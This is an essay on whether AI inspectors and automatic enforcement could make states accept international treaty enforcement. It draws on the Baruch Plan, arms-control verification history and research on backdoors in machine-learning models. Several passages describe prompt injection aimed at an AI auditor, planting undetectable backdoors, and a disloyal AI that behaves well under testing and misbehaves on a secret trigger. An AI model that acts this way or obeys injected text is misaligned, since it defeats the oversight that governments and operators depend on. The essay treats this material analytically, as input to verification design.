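# Would AI Verification and Automatic Enforcement Remove States' Reasons to Withhold Enforcement Power?

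## The enforcement powers states have refused to give up, and the AI proposal

Governments have signed thousands of treaties and, for many of them, agreed on ways to check compliance. They have seldom given an international body the power to punish a state that cheats. Members of the League of Nations applied its article on sanctions as they saw fit. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order. When a state breaks an arms control treaty, the other parties therefore usually decide for themselves afterwards whether to protest, retaliate, leave the treaty or let the matter drop.

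Artificial intelligence has revived an old idea for changing this. Software would monitor for violations, and when it found one, the penalty would follow without further negotiation. Whether states would accept this depends on why they refused earlier arrangements and whether those reasons still apply when software does the monitoring.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes the Prover, the state that tries to show that it complies, from the Verifier, the state that weighs the evidence. Under some treaties, each party is both. Enforcement power is the authority and the means to impose costs on a state that breaks a rule, without that state's consent at the time. A state may agree to a penalty in advance but resist it when it falls due. Authority and means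 can exist separately, as with a court that has no police or a strong navy that has no authority to act.

States have accepted verification far more readily than they have granted enforcement power. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), treaties now commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors regularly check participating states' declared stocks of nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, but neither gave anyone the power to punish it for what an inspector might find there.

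All enforcement has four steps: observing, finding a violation, deciding whether to act, and responding. For example, a treaty might limit how much uranium a country may enrich. A camera in the plant shows more machines running than the government declared. Inspectors then have to conclude that the state broke the limit, and did not just miscount or test some replacements. Other governments choose whether to act on that finding, and banks freeze accounts or ships turn back cargoes only after governments decide to act. Enforcement can fail at any step, and fixing one step does not fix the next, so even a perfect camera does not help if governments see the footage and choose to do nothing.

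Automatic enforcement is a response, fixed in advance, that follows a finding of violation without a new political decision. The finding or event that sets it off is called the trigger. Governments still decide how to respond, but they do so years earlier, when they write the treaty and do not yet know who will break it.

### The Baruch Plan

The postwar attempt to put atomic energy under international control shows all the old obstacles to international enforcement together. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Two months later a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a plan, written mostly by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe,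 2021) explains that the consultants assumed inspection alone would not suffice. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and to run every activity with a military use. In its covering letter, in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the committee favored this design over an agency with "merely police-like powers" that would have to cope with national atomic programs.

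Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had made US delegate to the Commission, took over much of this plan and added punishment. His speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, covers every link of the chain. The authority's staff would have free access to do their work. Finding a violation would be fairly easy, because only the authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so that anyone else visibly doing it would be "an unambiguous danger signal". The treaty would fix penalties for five offenses:

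- possessing or using a bomb
- possessing or separating bomb material
- seizing one of the authority's plants
- interfering with its activities
- running a dangerous project without its license

Baruch wanted these penalties to be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", and under his plan no state could veto penalties against itself.

Baruch argued for abolishing the veto because there would be too little time for a long debate about how to respond to a violation. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. This is close to the modern argument for automatic enforcement, but Baruch did not propose it. In the version that the Commission later adopted, the authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Governments would still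 have had to decide what to do, but no single government could have blocked the others.

The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the penalties. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, but one of the authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would have learned what the Soviet Union possessed before giving up much itself, and could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out at the time that the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its ores, and would have had to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

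Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home that evening summarizes his draft treaty. The signatories would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing stocks within three months. A committee would study policing and sanctions. The draft left penalties to each country's domestic law, so a government that built a bomb would have been responsible for punishing the offense. But in July, according to Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions under the Soviet plan too. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace.

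The Soviet position on inspection then softened, at least on paper, as cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its case looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November, Foreign Minister Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet program, and Stalin approved two days later. By the end of the year, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. The value of these concessions is doubtful, because Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the state's existence.

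The remaining open dispute was over the veto. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) called the veto over punishments the only major point of difference in a dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune*, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote took place in the Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place it in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have blocked the plan.

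The report then went to the Security Council, where Gromyko made his best argument. He agreed that violators must not go unpunished, but he wanted the Council to punish them under the Charter, with the veto intact. In the debate of 14 February 1947, he said that dropping the veto assumed the great powers would be the first to cheat (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He was right that the proposal assumed this, but several of the states most able to build a bomb also had a veto, and a treaty that could not be enforced against them would have missed much of the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, so the veto Baruch fought over probably mattered little either way.

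The plan was never adopted. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says it had no real chance of adoption by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The episode is a good record of the reasons governments give for refusing, but it is much weaker evidence that answering those reasons would have produced a treaty, because better inspection can answer an objection to inspectors without making a government want the treaty. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Americans were not simply seeking agreement either. A June 1946 telegram in the US State Department's files recommended offering inspection for all weapons of war, partly because a Soviet refusal would expose Moscow's claims as empty. Zaidi and Dafoe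 conclude that by the middle of the year both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, and that the talks had more than enough causes to fail.

States eventually accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and was closer to the Soviet offer than the American one. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), saw a great similarity between the treaty and a Soviet proposal of 1947. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, while five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The treaty kept verification from the plans of 1946, but not international ownership or punishment without a veto.

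### What AI is supposed to change

The AI proposal would replace people at two places in the chain. An AI inspector would do the observing and the finding by examining sites, records or computers and reporting whether a rule was kept. Automatic enforcement would carry out the remaining steps.

The strongest case for an AI inspector is that it would be cheap, discreet and impartial. Human inspectors are few and visit only occasionally, whereas software can check satellite images, sensor readings and company records day and night. It could also work inside a sealed computer that releases only the answer, so that no foreigner reads the files. Both sides could test the same program before they sign, whereas nobody can test a foreign official's loyalties.

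Baker argues that weak verification encourages cheating because a state has less to fear from breaking the rule, more reason to break it before its rival does, and a better chance of completing the violation. Continuous AI inspection would shorten the time in which a state could gain from cheating.

Parts of this are achievable. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious work. One method they describe combines special hardware in each data center with a separate facility that both sides have checked, where computations can run without revealing private data. They discuss verifying rules about AI, whether people or machines do the inspecting, but an AI inspector could also work in such a facility. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, which armies move around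 and keep secret, even after the same five years.

The argument for fixing the response in advance is that a government that catches an ally or a large trading partner cheating has strong reasons to call the evidence unclear and wait. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and every large data center needs a new license code each month to keep its chips running. If the AI inspector reports a run above the cap, the data center does not receive its next code and its chips stop. No government has to decide whether to act, and anyone considering cheating knows this beforehand.

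AI verification and automatic enforcement do not depend on each other. An AI inspector could report to a council of diplomats who then debate the response, as they always have, and an automatic penalty could follow a finding by human inspectors. A government might welcome one and refuse the other, so an objection to automatic penalties should not count against AI inspection.

Three reasons for refusal were already present in 1946. Governments distrust an inspector they suspect of serving a rival. They also fear espionage, because enough access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Finally, the strongest states insist on a great-power exemption, which frees them, in law or in practice, from enforcement that binds others.

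Automatic enforcement may give states three more reasons to withhold enforcement power. The first is irreversibility, because a state might no longer be able to leave or amend the system, especially if the enforcer is an artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The second is the loss of political discretion, a government's freedom to decide case by case whether and how to respond to a violation. The third is the fear of a runaway enforcer, a system that acts against its founders' intentions and that nobody can stop in time.

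AI and automatic enforcement could affect each of these six reasons in one of four ways. They may remove the reason, so that a government could no longer sensibly give it; weaken it, so that it still counts but might be outweighed by the benefits of a treaty; leave it unchanged; or shift the concern elsewhere, which is easy to mistake for removing it. The 1946 planners shifted the concern about inspection. Their plan made violations easier to spot by handing every dangerous plant to an international authority, but the Soviet Union then had to ask who would control the authority, and Baruch had to worry that a state might seize one of the plants. Similarly, a government that no longer fears foreign inspectors because an AI has replaced them may fear whoever trained the software.

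## Whether an AI inspector would be trusted

Governments have mostly sent their own people to check on rivals. In April 2026, participants in a research sprint at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre used its database of arms control agreements to find out who inspects whom. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, each side inspected the other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 53 percent of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out inspections under 26 percent, and an existing outside organization did so under 21 percent.

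The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 made extensive use of bilateral inspection. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) describe thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. The arrangement lasted thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither government had to believe the other's inspectors were fair, because each relied on its own. A biased inspector could do only limited harm, since no penalty followed automatically from a report. An AI inspector that serves both sides and can trigger a penalty would need much more trust.

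An AI inspector would be closer to an international secretariat, and states have sometimes preferred those for the hardest cases. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions handled only 21 percent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating. They conclude that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. But thirteen is a small sample, and challenge inspections are concentrated in multilateral treaties, where institutions do almost half the checking. Formal challenges also go unused when a great power backs the suspect, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, because some government has to make the accusation. They would let unusual patterns in computer use trigger an inspection automatically. Removing the need for an accuser is one of the better arguments for an AI inspector.

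Even if governments trusted an AI inspector, they would still have to decide how much inspection is enough. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific result, and the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such visits.

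Better software might have reduced the number of seismic events that could have been either earthquakes or nuclear tests. But opponents of a test ban could still have argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. That method was real, though its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects opponents of AI treaties to argue the same way, treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

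### How an AI inspector would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of examining a state's computers. A fixed test is software in which the parties specify every step beforehand. Both sides can read it line by line, but its designers have to foresee how a state might cheat. Human auditors can follow up something odd with a new test, but they remember what they saw. AI auditors could also devise new tests, and their operators could wipe their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough to do this. But nobody can read a large trained model line by line as they would a fixed test.

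Early versions of an AI inspector now exist. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, mentions one that Hausenloy and Li built on Anthropic's model Claude. It uses measurements such as a computer's power use and temperature to judge whether the machine was training a model or running one, and it cites its evidence. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a more complete prototype from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which places an AI auditor between a Prover's private files and a Verifier with questions about them.

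Rowstron's auditor is a program that relies on existing models rather than one trained for the purpose. It can use a small model on the same machine or send its questions to a commercial one, such as GPT or Gemini. In the prototype, the Prover chooses the commercial model and supplies the access key. Rival governments would be unlikely to leave that choice to the state under inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider an AI system that both sides trust to evaluate each other's models, but they warn that it depends on favorable developments in AI.

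The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. Both sides therefore have to trust the company that made the processor. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand a well-funded state. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that governments would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

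The inspector also needs evidence. Rowstron's auditor can list, read and search the files that the Prover offers. Before the audit begins, the Prover sends a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, so it cannot swap a file during the audit without being detected. But the Prover could still offer a cleaned-up set of files and use another set for its real work. Scher and Thiergart see the same difficulty in testing AI models, since a state might submit a harmless model and deploy a different one. They propose running the model in a sealed environment during both testing and deployment, and checking that the code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are the same.

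A Prover might also hide a sentence in the files that tells the auditor to ignore errors, an attack known as prompt injection. Rowstron sees no way to keep such sentences out without making the audit worse. Instead, both sides sign a running record of everything the auditor reads, so the Prover cannot later deny having planted the sentence. This may deter a company that fears going to court, but it would not stop a state that expects to get what it wants before anyone checks.

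The processor shows that the agreed auditor is running by taking a fingerprint of the program as it starts and signing the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. Rowstron's design makes the program's source public, so each side can work out the correct fingerprint and refuse to continue if the processor's fingerprint doesn't match. The fingerprint covers only what runs inside the sealed environment, so when the auditor consults a commercial model elsewhere, neither side can use the fingerprint to confirm which model answered. Rowstron expects newer chips to allow large models to run inside the sealed environment as well.

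The auditor reports a single word: true, false, unsure or error. It records its reasons in a log that only the Prover can decrypt. The log would help a state contest a finding against it, but the Verifier never learns why the auditor found nothing wrong.

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code did what the paper described. As a check, Rowstron also substituted wrong code, which the system distinguished from the right code. This is fair evidence that an AI can check code against a description of it. But a state hiding a weapons project would be trying to fool the auditor, unlike the researchers who wrote this code.

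A state given a copy of the inspector to test before signing could also use it to practice cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public testing and keeping others confidential. Cankaya proposes keeping the records so that newer software can re-examine them, which means a cheater would also have to fool future inspectors.

### Distrust of the builder

Even if the hardware works perfectly, a state might distrust an AI inspector because of who trained it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change the model's answer by slightly changing its input. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company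 can sell customers a service that changes the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

One of their methods works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, the codes computers use to confirm who sent a message. The doctored model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid hidden signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot practically find even one input on which it differs from an undoctored one.

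Another method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the whole model and its training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure and uses the agreed data, but tampers with the procedure's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result only for some simple kinds of model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time. They did not prove it for large language models, and an AI inspector would probably be one.

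Still, the result explains why distrust may shift from the inspector to its builder. A state that built the inspector could put a hidden signature in its own records so that the inspector would pass them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority whose supplier secretly builds in lists of people to spare and people to pursue. A treaty inspector's builder could do the same with facilities. If no test can rule out a backdoor, any government that dislikes a finding can call the inspector rigged, even if the builder is honest.

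That 2024 paper also offers a partial defense that removes backdoors without finding them. Suppose a saboteur has made an addition program give wrong answers for some sums. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The saboteur cannot predict these calculations. If the program is right most of the time, repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the correct sum. The method extends to tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or have some similar regularity. Nobody has shown that deciding whether a log reveals a forbidden training run is a task of that kind.

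A later result is more encouraging about language models. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which teach the model when to misbehave. If a defender has full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used, they can rerun the attacker's training to reconstruct the secret signal that triggers the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender must first obtain examples of the signal, and the proof does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write the backdoor directly into the model's weights. A state that trains the inspector alone can withhold the examples and use either method.

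### What rivals could do about it

Rivals could train the inspector together. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the trainer should prove that it followed the agreed procedure, and that several computers, at least one of them under honest control, should jointly generate the random numbers. This would block the strongest backdoor they described. An attacker would then have to work mainly through the training data, where Kaneko's result gives the defender a chance. That result does not cover training texts that an attacker crafts around a secret key. The proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. The procedure suits a trainer who supplies only computing power. If one country also supplies most of the expertise, the other has to accept design choices that it may not be able to judge.

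Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for building verification tools jointly before a treaty exists. The group spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI version would have to move much faster, and it is unclear who would take part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the US government's new evaluation process as voluntary and incomplete, and finds that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties.

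Governments could also test a finished inspector for loyalty. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how an institution might check that its AI systems still share its goals. Testers would place copies of a system in simulated situations, focusing on high-stakes ones, such as a crisis or suspicious behavior that the system ought to report. The testers would need to be at least as capable as the system, or it might notice a flaw in the simulation and behave well only during the test. Two rival states could adapt this method by showing copies of the inspector the same faked violation, attributed to each country in turn, and checking that the inspector reports it in both cases.

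This would expose crude favoritism, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a disloyal system could wait to misbehave until it saw an input that is hard to produce but easy to recognize, such as the factors of an enormous number. The hidden signatures of the 2022 backdoors are inputs of this kind. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the system whenever such an input appears and using transparency tools, which examine a model's internal computations. These tools might reveal why the model gave an answer, or let testers alter its beliefs so that it is sure nobody is testing it. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent systems. But they considered one institution testing its own AI, and two rivals would also have to agree on what the tools had found.

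It may be easier for each side to run its own model on the same evidence than to share an inspector. Cankaya's working paper shows how this might be possible without a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya has little hope for such a chip. Researchers have sabotaged a processor by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

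In Cankaya's design, devices on a data center's cables take hashes of the traffic to and from its AI servers. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover keeps the data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must bring the matching data into a sealed room in the same building. The room contains at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each computer gets the same data, repeats the original computation to check that the Prover described it truthfully, and then assesses whether the computation broke the rules. The computers compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room. Both governments have to examine only simple parts such as optical splitters, which are fused strands of glass that copy a light signal and contain no electronics to tamper with.

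The Verifier can check a random sample of a data center's computations rather than all of them. If 1 percent of the computations break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation, however large the data center is. This assumes that the inspector recognizes any violation it checks.

Requiring the computers to agree is easy when they repeat arithmetic, because with careful records they should get identical results. It is harder when they judge what a computation was for, because even without tampering, two models may disagree about whether a conversation helped someone design a weapon. The Prover could also program its computer to disagree with any unfavorable verdict. This would bring back a weaker form of the veto that Baruch tried to abolish. The Prover could block a verdict but could not hide that it had done so, because under Cankaya's rules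 any disagreement leads to an investigation. Cankaya leaves open how that investigation would work, which is partly a political question. If two computers out of three could decide, the veto would disappear, but the governments would have to agree on the third party.

Running separate models is the most promising of these remedies because it resembles what states have accepted before. Each government relies on its own inspector, as in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, so a backdoor in the rival's model matters much less. But the design is still a draft that nobody has fully built, and its open problems include detecting backdoors and protecting inspector models from manipulation. It also needs people to guard the equipment, check the cables and take parts to a laboratory, so a government that adopted it to keep foreign inspectors out would still have some at its data centers.

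### Whether human auditors would be enough

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that states could skip most of this. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but could not change anything. AI companies already collect most of this material, so nothing new would have to be invented to give inspectors access. Governments would also track chip production and sales to find hidden projects. Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that this exposes trade secrets by arguing that a determined state can steal them anyway.

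Inspectors who only walked through a data center would learn little. As AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces. Choussat and Khoja largely avoid this problem by giving inspectors access to records and employees as well as machines. A government could falsify the records, but it would need help from many employees, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They expect this safeguard to weaken as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what a company is doing.

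Auditors may also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A few dozen auditors also could not read everything a large company writes down. Choussat and Khoja suggest that they use AI to search for suspicious material, either the company's own systems or outside ones that the auditors trust. If they use the company's own, the company under inspection would control the software that selects what the auditors see.

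Human auditors would probably be enough for a first agreement between governments that badly wanted one, so a treaty does not have to wait for an AI inspector that everyone trusts. They are less suited to automatic enforcement, which needs a quick and definite finding, because they may argue for weeks about how to interpret a log. If a treaty does use an AI inspector, it will most likely be as a tool that each government's auditors bring with them. Only the government that sends the inspector has to trust it, but the other government has to let a foreign model read its files.

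## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A government that lets a foreign AI model read its files must worry about what the model might pass on. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of worry is the main obstacle to arms control in general. They model two states, one that may arm in secret and one that monitors it and can respond with war or with weapons of its own. For a deal to work, monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal.

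Suppose a secret weapons program has a chance λ of succeeding in any period, and monitors have a chance τ of noticing a program that has not yet succeeded. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns of a success immediately, so cheating is detected with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). A state that gets caught loses the concessions it received under the deal. It will comply if the value of those concessions, multiplied by that probability, is at least as large as its expected gain from arming. This sets a minimum for τ. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the access that raises τ also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war (the transparency-security trade-off). If inspectors need a 60 percent chance of noticing a program, but any access that gives them more than 40 percent also shows them how to destroy the country's air defenses, no deal is possible.

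The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, so an inspector that reported only whether a state complied would remove the obstacle to a deal. This result assumes that governments want to save the cost of an arms race and can always divide the savings. Stalin, however, probably would not have given up the bomb on any terms. The model also assumes that monitors never raise false alarms.

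The historical record fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had fallen, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty became possible after American negotiators proposed a sensor for the gate of a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was banned, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

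### Espionage in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programs and protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, so any inspection thorough enough to rule out weapons would also have helped Washington find ways to reach him.

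The United States did use the inspections to spy. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that in January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. The United States reportedly gave UNSCOM the messages about weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that information from UNSCOM's work had helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. American officials told *Time* that they had spied only to help the inspectors.

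Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a second operation, which had no such excuse. In 1996, UNSCOM needed equipment to send pictures from its cameras around Iraq to its Baghdad headquarters. The *Washington Post* reported that the American technicians who installed the equipment hid antennas in it that picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The report relied on unnamed officials, and the White House would not comment on it directly. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, went further, claiming that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not prove all of his claims.

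The operation that Washington admitted is enough to show that Saddam's fear was reasonable. That fear does not explain all of Iraq's obstruction, because for years Iraq was also hiding most of its biological weapons program, which came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 1996, however, Iraq had suspended its programs, and American officials still took its refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. This conclusion is hard to establish because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended.

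An AI inspector is also equipment that one government may have rigged. The state under inspection needs to see everything the equipment sends out, to prevent a repeat of what happened in Iraq.

### Checks that return only a verdict

Nuclear physicists have worked on this problem for decades, because inspectors cannot look inside a warhead without learning how to build one. Treaties have mostly avoided the question. As *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia assigned a number of warheads to each missile or bomber, so inspectors did not have to examine the warheads. Laboratories have also built machines that measure a warhead and show only whether it is genuine. But inspectors may suspect that the host rigged the machine, and the host may suspect that the machine keeps a secret record.

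Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never records the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The inspector shines a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto a row of detectors, where the neutrons create bubbles. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles, and a certain part of a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700. Before the inspector arrives, the host secretly loads that detector with 500 bubbles. If the warhead is genuine, every detector in the row ends up with about 1,200, so the inspector sees the same flat result as if there had been no warhead. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles produces a total of 1,300 instead of about 1,200.

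The host might try to load the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also brings in a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice. The host prepares a set of detectors for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. With one reference warhead and one fake, a cheating host escapes detection half the time in one round and once in 32 times over five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent. A host that cheats also risks exposing its design, because the bubbles no longer add up to a flat result.

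The 2014 results came from calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports an experimental test of the method on patterns of steel and aluminum cubes. The genuine pattern gave a flat result, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, which had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one, differed from the expected result by an amount that a genuine item would show about 1.3 percent of the time. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

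*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports another experiment, which hides the warhead's composition behind a filter whose contents inspectors don't know. Inspectors can still work out an upper limit on the warhead's mass, but putting one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that limit useless to them. Even so, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes checking warheads without revealing their design as a long-standing challenge.

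Data centers are easier to check because the evidence is already digital. Cankaya's design, which lets only hashes and the sealed room's verdicts leave the building, also addresses the problem of the hidden antennas. A splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier's devices send, and the Prover calculates the same hashes to confirm that the devices sent nothing else. A rigged device might still signal through slight changes in the timing or color of its light, so the Prover converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. A second splitter lets the Verifier check that the Prover did not change the message.

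Random sampling also limits how much data the inspector reads. The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data center, so a larger data center exposes a smaller share of its work.

Reading a file does not change an AI inspector's weights. The file's contents remain only in the computer's memory and in any records the software saves, so operators can erase what the inspector has read by clearing both and restarting it from the original copy.

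Proving to a rival that the data is gone is harder. Cankaya describes a test for the data center's own machines. A machine's memory is filled with random data that it cannot compress, and the machine must then return randomly chosen pieces of that data within a short deadline. A machine that had kept the old data would not have room for all the new data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take too long. The test takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. It should also work on the inspector's computer, and the Prover could also refuse to let that computer leave the building.

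Cryptography may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover could show that a particular model produced a particular output without giving any foreign computer access to the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 1,500 words of text. Running the same computation without a proof takes about a second or less. Proofs at this speed could cover only a small sample of what a large data center does.

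### How much a verdict can carry

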